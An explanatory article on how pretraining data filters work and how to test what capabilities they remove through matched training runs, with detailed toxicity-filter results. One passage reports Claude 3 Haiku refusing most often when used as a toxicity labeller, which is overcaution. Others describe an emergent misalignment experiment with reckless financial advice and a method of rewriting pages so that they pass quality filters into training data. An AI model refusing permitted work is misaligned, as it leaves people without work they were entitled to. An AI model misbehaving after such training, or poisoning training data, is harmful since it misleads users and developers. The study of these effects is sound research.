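# Training language models with and without filtered-out data to find which capabilities a filter removes

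## What do training-data filters remove, and why train a model to find out?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text, most of which comes from the public web. Developers run this text through filters, which are rules or classifiers that determine which pages or passages stay in the training data. Some filters target insults, others target badly written pages, and newer ones target knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. It is hard to tell from the filter itself what abilities the finished model will lose. The most direct way to find out is an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of training and measures the effect. In this case, researchers train one model with the text that the filter discards and an otherwise identical model without it, then compare what the two can do.

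These filters act on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, has around 250 billion pages, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024).

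The measure of how badly the model predicts is its loss, the average over all *N* tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and measured a loss of 2.40 per token on web text that they had kept out of training. Raising *e* to the power of 2.40 gives a perplexity of about 11, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

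Pretraining adjusts the parameters to lower this number. A discarded page is not included in the sum, so it has no effect on the parameters. The model may still learn what the page contained from pages that pass the filter. This possibility causes most of the difficulty in judging filters.

### How a filter handles one document

Albalak and colleagues split every method of selecting data into a function that gives each document a number and a rule that turns the number into a decision. For example, a developer might filter a forum thread in which football fans argue about a referee. After software extracts the text from the page, a toxicity classifier, which is a model that estimates whether a text is abusive, might give the thread a score of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter then discards the thread if its score reaches a threshold the developer has chosen. The thread would be kept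 at a threshold of 0.2 but discarded at 0.1, including any polite replies, because this type of filter acts on whole documents.

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from the company Jigsaw, and they point out that its scores give the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it may well be milder.

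Small changes in the threshold greatly change how much text a filter removes. Welbl and colleagues applied Perspective to C4, a corpus of English pages from one 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57%, and 0.05 kept 22%. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or higher, so the classifier rated nearly everything removed at 0.05 as more likely harmless than toxic.

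When a high score marks desirable text, the filter removes pages that score below the threshold. FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, has a companion set filtered this way, using an educational score from 0 to 5. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion tokens, and raising it to 3 removes about three quarters of those, leaving 1.3 trillion.

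A filter doesn't need a strict cut-off. For GPT-3, OpenAI added a random draw, so a page with a low quality score still had some chance of staying in. Albalak and colleagues recommend this for quality filters because no reference set of good writing contains examples of every kind of good writing.

### The kinds of filter

The crudest filter is a word list. The makers of C4 removed every document that contained any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus with and without this step. The filter cut it from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the removed documents were on average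 about three times as long as the ones that stayed. Longer texts have more chances to contain a listed word. The filter also removes documents regardless of how the word is used. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found a collection of historical newspapers in which one of the common "bad words" always referred to female dogs or other animals.

Heuristic filters use simple features of the text, such as the number of sentences. C4's rules dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages with placeholder text. The FineWeb team removed documents in which 12% or fewer of the lines ended in punctuation, a sign of menus and keyword lists, and this rule alone removed 10% of the tokens. Such rules take little enough compute to run on billions of pages, but they don't measure what the text means. Albalak and colleagues give the example of a rule that deletes files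 whose lines are all nearly the same length, which suits computer code but would probably delete a lot of poetry if applied to ordinary text.

Toxicity classifiers learn from examples instead of relying on a list or a count. Perspective's developers trained it on online comments rated by human annotators, and they define toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". A classifier can misjudge text that differs from its training data. When Arnett and colleagues ran an existing web-trained classifier on old public-domain documents, it tended to give higher scores to texts with many capital letters and seemed oversensitive to words such as "army" and "fear".

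A quality classifier keeps pages that resemble a chosen reference set, whereas a toxicity filter removes pages that resemble toxic examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and selected web pages from unfiltered Common Crawl, then scored the rest of the crawl by its resemblance to the first group. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filters that specify what to remove from filters that specify what to keep. A page unlike any of the classifier's examples will tend to pass a toxicity filter and fail a quality filter. Longpre and colleagues caution that they use "toxic" and "quality" to mean only that a document triggered the classifier, whether or not a human reader would agree.

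Filters for dangerous knowledge are newer. They look for documents, or passages within them, that teach a subject the developer does not want the model to master, such as the production of biological weapons. A quality filter should make the model better in general, but a dangerous-knowledge filter should make the trained model worse at one thing and leave it unchanged at everything else.

In several recent projects, the filter relies on the judgments of a general language model made by another organisation, often one whose parameters anyone can download. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the standard method. The team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, score 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate those scores. Running the small model over all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Using a small model saves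 money. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling even the reduced educational set with a commercial model, Google's Gemini Flash, would cost about 46 million US dollars. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports using the same method for a German-language phone model, with a model from the French company Mistral as the judge. Arnett and colleagues compared three models for their own toxicity labels. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and rated too harshly, and GPT-3.5 rated too leniently. They chose Llama 3.1, partly because others could download it and repeat the work, though they had only a handful of human-rated passages to check it against.

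### Three ways to find out what a filter does

One can test the classifier, read the discarded text, or train models with and without that text. They answer different questions.

Researchers test the classifier on texts whose correct labels are already known. They measure precision, the share of removed text that should have been removed, and recall, the share of the target text that the filter removed. Raising one usually lowers the other. The *LittleLearner* project's filter was meant to keep only training text no harder than the American fifth grade. On two sets of graded reading material, it let through almost nothing above that level, but it also discarded around 60% of the suitable texts.

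This kind of test depends on accurate labels. The FineWeb classifier reached 82% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but it was tested against Llama's own scores, so the figure measures how well the small model imitates the large one. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to score 100 pages using the same instructions, and their scores were 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The pages were chosen because the classifier was easy to sway on them, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. A classifier's test score also doesn't directly determine how well it works as a filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that label errors badly weaken filtering meant to remove a capability, but that a poor classifier can still make an effective filter if the developer sets it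 to catch nearly everything.

Reading the discarded text shows what a filter removed. Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents that C4's word list had removed and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others held scientific and medical writing, or legal and political documents. Nobody would have learned this from the list alone, and it is a strong reason to distrust the list. But it doesn't show how the filtering affected what a model trained on C4 can do. Similarly, Dodge and colleagues found more negative sentiment around the word "Arab" than around "Jewish" in the text that C4 kept, and a matching bias in a model trained on C4, but they state that they have not shown that one caused the other.

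Only training a model can show which capabilities a filter removes. Suppose a classifier for insults passes its test, and a reader confirms that the pages it discarded are full of insults. A company then wants to use a model trained on the remaining pages to moderate a forum, where it must recognise insults. The model has hardly seen any, so it might fail, or it might have learned enough from novels, court reports and dictionaries. Neither check shows which will happen. Longpre and colleagues trained models without toxic text and found that they wrote less of it and were also worse at detecting it.

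The FineWeb project gives two more cases in which inspection was a weak guide. In the first, the team derived 16 promising heuristic rules by comparing the statistics of a better and a worse set of pages. They then tested each rule by training a small model on 28 billion tokens, and kept only the three that stood out. In the second, a step meant to remove duplicate pages across many years of Common Crawl had discarded 90% of an old snapshot. The team compared the two portions and found that the 10% kept was worse training material than the rest. Inspecting the pages afterwards confirmed this, since the kept text had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

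Testing a filter by training models is hard because it takes a lot of computation. Each model that Welbl and colleagues trained used 128 of Google's specialised processor cores for about five days, and Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of similar size. The results also mean little without control runs, because a filtered model has usually been trained on less text as well as different text.

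### Relying on someone else's filter

Many developers download a corpus that somebody else has filtered instead of running a filter themselves. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, lists FineWeb's educational subset among its training data and notes that the filter had removed about 92% of the original. The FineWeb team filtered the data with a classifier built from the judgements of a Meta model, so any fault in those judgements or in the classifier carries over into EngGPT2.

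One such fault is bias. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that 0.0009% of the documents in the educational subset contain African American Language, against 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a web corpus with relatively little filtering. The two corpora differ in other ways too, so the filter may not account for the whole two-hundredfold gap. Another fault is error. If the judge's scores are too high, as the human ratings from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz suggest, the classifier learns to score too high as well.

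Tampering is the least studied of the three. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep the information and change only the presentation. Between 5% and a little over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on which of three public quality filters they used. Anyone who publishes web pages could do the same, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors might use this method to get their material into training data. They did not test the more direct attack of altering the judge model or the classifier itself. A developer who has only the filtered corpus would have difficulty noticing either attack.

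The FineWeb team released the full 15 trillion tokens as well as the educational subset, and Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without its word-list filter. Outsiders can therefore train a model on each version and compare the two models. They cannot do this when a developer publishes only the text the filter kept, or nothing.

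## How must the comparison be set up?

A filtered model may score lower than an unfiltered one because of which text the filter removed, or because the model had too little text to learn from. The difference may also be due to chance, since two training runs rarely give the same score even on identical data. Separating these causes takes extra training runs, with a different kind of run to test each one.

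### Less text, or the wrong text?

Comparing the filtered model with an unfiltered baseline gives the filter's whole effect. Write *S* for the score on a test of some capability *c*, such as answering medical questions. The total loss of that capability (a fall in a test score, not the prediction loss that training reduces) is

$$T_c = S_c(\text{unfiltered}) - S_c(\text{filtered})$$

This tells a developer what using the filter would cost, but not why. For that the developer needs matched random removal: a third model, trained after dropping the same amount of text at random. The part of the loss due to the filter's choices is

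$$F_c = S_c(\text{random removal}) - S_c(\text{filtered})$$

and the rest, *T* minus *F*, is the price of having less text.

In an invented example, the unfiltered model scores 84, the random-removal model 82 and the filtered model 78. The total loss is 6 points, of which 2 come from having less text and 4 from which text the filter removed. If the random-removal model had also scored 78, the whole loss would have come from having less text, and the developer could probably recover it by collecting more text of any kind. Either loss can also be negative. A quality filter that works should beat random removal, so its *F* should be below zero.

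Many studies lack the third model, which is trained on a random sample the same size as the filtered data. When Longpre and colleagues removed every C4 document with a toxicity score above 0.3, which left 61% of the corpus, average performance on question answering fell by 2.7%. They acknowledge that the smaller amount of data may have caused the fall, but they did not train a model on a random 61% of C4 to check.

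The control corpus should have the same number of tokens as the filtered corpus, not the same number of documents. C4's word list removed mostly long documents. A control that dropped 8% of documents at random, as many as the word list did, would have kept about 182 billion tokens, compared with 156 billion in the filtered corpus, and part of the effect of having less data would have looked like an effect of the word list.

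Sometimes the unfiltered baseline has no practical meaning, because the developer has more text than the training budget allows. Then only *F* matters. In one such case, *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens filtered from three web datasets, and compared them with models trained on a uniformly random sample. The filtered data did better on eight common tasks. *Primus* (2025) used the same control to test deduplication of cybersecurity text. Deduplication had shrunk 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion, so the team also drew 0.23 billion tokens at random from the original set. They trained a copy of an existing 8-billion-parameter model on each version for two passes, and the deduplicated version did much better on cybersecurity questions. A comparison with the full 1.21 billion tokens would have put the deduplicated set at a disadvantage, because it was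 about five times smaller.

One random sample may not be enough, because a different draw gives a different control. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports scores for models trained on three random draws from FineWeb's educational subset. In one setting, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.26 points across draws and 0.41 across repeated training runs on one draw. In a larger setting, the figures were 0.45 and 0.09, so repeating only the training would have underestimated the variation in the control's scores by a factor of five.

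### Inverse filters, rejected text, add-backs and replacements

An inverse filter removes the opposite end of the score range, such as the least toxic documents, to test whether the direction of the filter matters. Longpre and colleagues trained one model without the 27% of C4 that their classifier rated lowest in quality, and another without a similar share from the top. Average question answering rose by 1.2% without the lowest-rated documents and fell by 3.1% without the highest-rated ones, a gap of more than 4 points between models trained on corpora of similar size. Their inverse toxicity filter gave the best results on recognising toxic text. But removing opposite ends of a score range doesn't always have opposite effects, since both quality filters made the models write more toxic text. An inverse filter can't replace random removal, because it changes the mix of the corpus as much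 as the original filter does.

Training a model only on the rejected text shows whether that text is useful for learning. *The FineWeb Datasets* used this design for the old crawl in which the 90% of text that deduplication discarded turned out to be better than the rest. One model was trained on the roughly 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept, and the other on 171 billion of the tokens it had removed. This comparison can reveal that a filter discards better text than it keeps. It can't show which abilities a model loses when the filter is applied, because a model trained on the remaining text may learn the same abilities from other pages.

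Add-back runs return a share of the discarded text, say 1%, 5% or 25%, to the corpus and trace how the capability recovers. If it recovers, the missing text was the cause. The curve also shows how much of the capability comes back when the filter misses some text, and the smallest shares matter most here. *DETER* (2026), which tests ways to keep medical knowledge out of a model, cites earlier evidence that a model's prediction loss on the filtered subject drops quickly once even a few documents slip through. With the classifier set for the best balance of precision and recall, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in the corpus. So a filter that catches 85% of a subject may remove much less than 85% of the skill, and an add-back experiment that starts at 25% would miss the steep part of the curve. In a related experiment on fine-tuning data, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and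 colleagues, 2026) mixed examples of bad behaviour into two ordinary datasets at 10%, 25% and 50%, with a clean version of each for comparison. Returned text should replace randomly chosen text, or the corpus will grow with the share returned.

Researchers can replace the filtered-out text with similar but harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study with 6.9-billion-parameter models, replaced the text that its filters for dangerous biology removed. This keeps the corpus at full size, and if the new text covers the same subject at the same level, it also separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of the subject. For example, a developer who swaps insulting forum threads for polite ones about the same football matches can tell whether a capability depends on the insults or on forum text in general. But the model also learns from the replacement text, so the result measures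 the difference between the effects of two kinds of text, and the researcher has to justify calling them similar.

### Equal tokens or equal passes

Filtering shrinks the corpus, so researchers have to decide how long to train on what remains. Suppose the full corpus has 100 billion tokens and the filter keeps 60 billion. If both models train on 100 billion tokens, the filtered model goes through its corpus about 1.7 times. If both make one pass, the filtered model trains on 40% fewer tokens and gets fewer parameter updates. Training on equal tokens uses the same amount of compute for both models and measures the effect of losing variety in the data. With equal passes, the difference between the models also reflects the filtered model's shorter training. The random-removal model must follow the same rule as the filtered model.

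Longpre and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens. Each model trained for 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens at their batch size, which is close to one pass over C4. The strictest toxicity filter left 61% of the data, so the model trained with that filter would have gone through its data roughly one and a half times.

Repeating training data does less harm than one might expect, at least at very small scale. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that models with 146 million parameters, trained on only 100 million different tokens, did best after 59 passes over the data. Removing duplicates beforehand did not change that number. It did raise test loss, but the test text came from ordinary C4, which includes duplicates. Filtering experiments can have the same problem, because loss measured on unfiltered text penalises a model for lacking what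 the filter removed. *DETER* measured loss separately on held-out text that passes the filter and on medical text.

A small experiment can also hide the harm from having too little data. Reflection pretrained its 501-billion-parameter model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique, and made 2.3 passes over its code data on average. A test model a hundredth of the size would never run out of new text, so a harsh filter would seem to have no downside. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fixing this by shrinking each data source in proportion to the length of the test run, so that the small model makes as many passes over it as the large one will.

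### The stage at which text is removed

Developers now train models in several stages. Midtraining, a shorter stage with more mathematics, code and instructions, often follows the main body of pretraining, and fine-tuning on example conversations comes after that. A filter applied at one stage doesn't remove data from the others. *Deep Ignorance* tested different combinations of filters on the main pretraining data and on the data for the final phase of pretraining, and the combinations differed in how well they removed the target knowledge and preserved everything else.

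Later training stages can also outweigh the effect of an early filter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether removing discussion of AI from the training text improves models' behaviour when the team also adds synthetic text that portrays AI favourably. Filtering brought small gains in most settings, but none when the team continued pretraining on the synthetic text after midtraining. An experiment that stops after pretraining may therefore report an effect that is absent from the finished model.

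### Prompting or fine-tuning before the test

Researchers can test a pretrained model by prompting it with the question and perhaps a few solved examples, or they can first fine-tune it on the training half of the test dataset. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned for their question-answering and toxicity-recognition tests, arguing that if every model gets identical fine-tuning, any systematic difference must come from pretraining. That is sound up to a point, but fine-tuning can supply what the filter removed. A model that saw few insults in pretraining will see many during 10,000 steps of training on labelled hate speech. A loss that remains after fine-tuning is therefore real, but one that disappears might still affect a user who only prompts the model. Longpre and colleagues write that they can't establish how their findings carry over to prompting, though they suspect a strong correlation.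 To measure how much toxic text the models write, they did not fine-tune, but collected 25 continuations per prompt and counted those that Perspective rated as toxic.

Prompting, by contrast, can underestimate what a model has learned. A base model may have learned the answer but fail to give it in the form the test requires, so a filter that removes question-and-answer pages could appear to have removed knowledge.

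### How small a loss can an experiment detect?

The random seed sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training documents. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) covers fifty pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way across seeds, but a few runs were outliers, and a researcher with one run per condition cannot tell whether it is an outlier. Fixing only the starting values or only the document order reduces the variation little. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss for a 300-million-parameter model was 0.0076 when only the starting values changed, 0.0072 when only the order changed, and 0.0082 when both did.

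Let σ be the standard deviation of a test score across seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 times σ. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) treats a difference as larger than run-to-run variation only when it is at least about twice that. With *n* runs per condition, the smallest difference that passes is

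$$D_{\min} \approx 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If σ is 1 point in the invented example, the threshold with single runs is 2.8 points. The total loss of 6 points and the 4 points due to the filter's choices both exceed it, but the 2 points due to having less text do not. Two runs per condition lower the threshold to 2.0 points, and four lower it to 1.4. A true loss equal to the threshold will go undetected about half the time, so finding "no significant loss" from a single pair of runs is weak evidence that there was no loss.

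The same calculation can be done with results from *ReScraper* (2026), which trained a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each of two versions of cleaned web text. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. With one run per version, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.0105, only slightly less than the measured gap of 0.012. Five seeds per version lower that threshold to below 0.005. In this experiment, the worst run on the better corpus scored higher than the best run on the other.

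Most teams don't have enough compute to repeat every training run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that its experiments at 3 billion parameters alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so the team repeated only the configuration that mattered most to its conclusions. Longpre and colleagues trained each of their 28 models once, so the small differences between neighbouring thresholds in their results could be due to chance.

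The noise can also be estimated with less computation than repeating whole training runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. They found that the variation in a score over the last saved versions of a single run closely tracked the variation between runs. Over the last 30 saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. Another method is to repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports running the last 10% three times on different data. The average over ten tests ranged only from 55.5 to 55.7, but the score on one test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. A filter usually damages one or two abilities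 and leaves the average about the same, so its effects appear in the individual scores, where the noise is greatest. The three runs also shared their first 90% of training, so they probably understate the noise between fully separate runs.

The error bars that papers usually report reflect the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, for a fine-tuned model, the variance from retraining was roughly twice the variance from question sampling. Some teams set a fixed threshold instead. Reflection converts each change in loss into an equivalent change in compute and ignores changes under 5%. Chen and colleagues count a bad behaviour as having emerged only if it rises by more than harmless fine-tuning changes it in the same model.

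### An experiment on fine-tuning data

Rosser and Lee used most of these designs on a single dataset in an experiment they posted in 2026 on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish. They studied fine-tuning, in which example conversations teach a model to act as an assistant. Models pick up habits at this stage, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee tested whether they could remove a habit by finding and deleting the examples responsible, then training again.

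They started from the midtrained version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's real fine-tuning data. They then chose seven habits in which the trained model differed from the starting model, including using bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, validating feelings, and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they ranked all the examples by estimated responsibility for it, removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the new model with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers to 100 questions per habit.

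Rosser and Lee ranked documents in four ways. The first had a language model read and score every document. The second used a probe, which is a simple classifier, to score the model's internal activations. The third compared how fine-tuning had shifted those activations, and the fourth used a method called EK-FAC to estimate each document's influence from the training gradients. To check that the rankings could work, they first mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then used each method to remove 6,000 documents. The last column below gives *F*, calculated with the misbehaviour rate as the score.

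| Method that picked the 6,000 documents | Reckless documents among them | Misaligned answers | Reduction beyond random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% | – |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% | – |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% | 1.79 points |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% | 7.80 points |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% | 11.29 points |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% | 13.94 points |

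Random removal cut the misbehaviour by nearly 5 points, though it left the proportions of the mixture unchanged. Without this baseline, EK-FAC would appear to have cut the misbehaviour by a third. EK-FAC also found more of the reckless documents than the activation method but reduced misbehaviour much less, so counting correct removals would have wrongly ranked it higher.

On the real fine-tuning data, the rankings mostly failed. Removing the top 10% of documents did no better than random removal for almost every habit, and removing 25% was not significantly better than random either. Only about 0.2% of the documents paired "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern", yet models trained without the top 10% validated feelings as much as before. In one test, Rosser and Lee removed more and more documents that the judge had linked to presenting both sides, and the habit weakened only as fast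 as when they removed documents at random. The probe appeared to succeed in removing references to ethical theories, but that training run seemed to have failed, since the resulting model resembled the starting model on every other habit too.

Refusal was the exception, because removing the documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest reduced it more than random removal did. Models fine-tuned only on coding problems showed the other habits, some more weakly, but did not refuse any more than the starting model. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of refusal documents to the coding data, refusal returned, at a higher level than in the model trained with only the top 10% removed. Because of this result, refusal is the only habit for which they have good evidence that particular documents taught it.

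Their favoured explanation is that OLMo had already learned the other habits in midtraining, which included 100 billion tokens rich in instructions and reasoning, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. The starting model gave a usable assistant-like answer only 14.5% of the time, against 49% after their fine-tuning, so some of what they measured as new habits may have been the ability to stay on task. They also repeated the filtering for two habits, starting from a version of OLMo without midtraining. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

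One commenter suspected that any assistant-like text strengthens a whole persona, including its habits, and that the features responsible are spread through the data in ways no ranking can pick out. If so, deleting documents would fail even if fine-tuning did teach the habits. In a small replacement experiment, Rosser and Lee had stripped the bold markers from the training documents, and the model used bold as often as before. Another commenter challenged this result, and the disagreement remains open. They reported that a quick replication, done with Claude, did reduce bold text once the markers were removed from the right documents. The starting model used bold in 69% of its answers in that replication, against 29% in the original experiment, possibly because the questions differed.

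An author also agreed in the comments that the work isn't relevant to pretraining. A pretraining filter acts before the model has learned any behaviors, so the failure of these rankings is not evidence that such filters fail.

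## Does filtering toxic text weaken a model's ability to recognise toxicity?

Yes, and stricter filters weaken it more. The fullest evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, whose mildest filters reduced recognition so little that the effect could be chance. Their strictest filter, which removed about two fifths of the text, clearly reduced it. A later experiment instead added posts from an abusive forum to the training data. The resulting models recognised toxicity better and, after some correction, also wrote less toxic text than a model trained without the forum. Researchers now disagree about whether developers should filter toxic text at all.

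### Fifteen models and four tests

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, 15 of them to test toxicity filters. They used two corpora for these tests, C4, this time without its word-list step, and the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of 22 sources that include books, medical papers, legal texts, computer code and web pages. For each corpus they trained one model on everything, five on the text that scored below a Perspective threshold (0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3), and one on the text that passes C4's word list. On C4 they also trained a model with an inverse filter, which removed the documents that scored below 0.06.

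Longpre and colleagues measured toxicity identification by fine-tuning each model separately on three labelled datasets and testing it on examples held back from training. In Social Bias Frames, the task is to judge whether a post is offensive. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them toxic only by implication. DynaHate contains texts that people wrote over several rounds to fool a hate-speech classifier, and the tests used rounds 3 and 4. The score is AUC-ROC, the chance, as a percentage, that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50.

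The models were tested for toxic generation with sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic and half harmless, and with a separate set of prompts that mention gender, race or religion. Perspective classified each continuation as toxic or not.

The table gives the percentage change from the model trained on the whole corpus, averaged over the four identification tests and over the three generation tests. A negative change means the model is worse at identifying toxicity in the first group, but produces less toxic text in the second.

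| Filter | C4 kept | Identification | Generation | Pile kept | Identification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (drops scores below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 | – | – | – |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | 99.1% | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | 97.4% | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | 90.8% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | 80.7% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
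| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | 60.1% | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| Word list | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | 70.7% | −1.6 | −28.0 |

The strictest filter reduced performance much more on some toxicity tests than on others, which an average score would hide. Compared with the model trained on all of C4, the model trained with this filter dropped from 91.2 to 89.4 on Social Bias Frames and from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen. The drops were larger on the two rounds of DynaHate, whose texts people had designed to be hard, with scores falling from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. A developer who checked only ToxiGen would have concluded that the filter did almost no harm.

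The same filter cut toxic generation by half, but much of it remained. The unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 85% of toxic prompts, and the strictly filtered model did so for 55%.

### Missing toxicity or missing text?

Without repeated runs, the smaller changes in the table are hard to tell from chance, but another experiment in the study gives a rough estimate of the noise. Longpre and colleagues removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile and tested the resulting models on the same four tests. Removing Wikipedia, code, legal texts, academic papers, medical papers or the small group of social sources changed identification by between −0.4% and +0.2%. If these sources matter little for recognising insults, that spread is about the size of the noise. The 0.5% loss at the mildest threshold is then barely distinguishable from noise, while losses of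 1.6% and more are well outside that range.

Within each corpus, all the filtered models are compared with the same unfiltered model, so a lucky run of that model would make every filter look harmful. But the two corpora have separate baselines and show the same steady decline, so a lucky baseline is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

These runs also partly substitute for the missing random-removal control. Removing code and mathematics left 80.9% of the Pile, almost the same share as the 0.5 threshold left. The model trained without them scored 0.2% higher on identification, while the model trained without toxic text scored 1.6% lower. Removing books lowered the score by 1.3%, and removing OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, lowered it by 1.5%, although each removal took out only 7% of the corpus. Books and web pages also had the highest concentration of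 text that the classifier rated toxic.

So the loss seems to depend much more on which text is removed than on how much. Removing the same amount of text at random would give stronger evidence. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the one without code spent more of its training on ordinary prose, which may have helped it.

### How strong is the case for an inverse filter?

The model trained with the inverse filter scored best on all four identification tests, so Longpre and colleagues advise developers who care about toxic domains to apply inverse filters. The evidence for this advice comes from one model on one corpus, and is weaker than the evidence that filtering out toxic text weakens recognition. The inverse filter also changed the corpus only slightly, raising the share of text with a toxicity score above 0.3 from 39% of C4 to about 43%. It would be surprising if that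 shift alone improved recognition by 1.4% and raised toxic generation by 15.6%.

Perhaps the pages with the lowest toxicity scores are poor training material. The question-answering results fit this idea. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one set of questions and tested it on about thirty others, grouped by subject. Training on the 92% of C4 that the inverse filter left raised the average score by 1.7%, with gains of 4.9% on academic questions and 4.1% on common-sense questions, neither of which has an obvious connection with toxicity.

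The ordinary toxicity filters changed the same question-answering average by +0.2% at a threshold of 0.95, −1.2% at 0.7 and −2.7% at 0.3. Scores fell 4.4% on questions drawn from the web and 3.8% on questions drawn from Wikipedia, but only 0.3% on academic questions. The source-removal runs can't show how much of this drop came from having less data, because their results depended heavily on which source was removed. Removing code lowered question-answering scores by 0.1%, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 4.8%.

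The content of the removed text may also be partly responsible. Documents in C4 with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as average, and in both C4 and the Pile, more toxic documents had higher quality scores. Books had the most profanity and sexual content in the Pile and were also among its best-written sources. A filter aimed at insults will therefore remove a lot of long, well-edited prose.

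### Adding 4chan to the training data

Based on their results, Longpre and colleagues also advised developers to use pretraining to build a model's ability to recognise toxicity, even if the base model is less polite, because they can reduce toxic output afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text and then correcting the models.

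They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which they treated as clean, plus varying amounts of text from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of rules. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% of the training data in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models with different seeds at each step. They kept the amount of C4 the same so that no model could do worse because it had seen less clean text. As a result, the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall.

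This is close to an add-back run, except that the added text was an extreme sample from outside C4 rather than text a filter had removed from it. The text that filters actually remove is mostly much milder.

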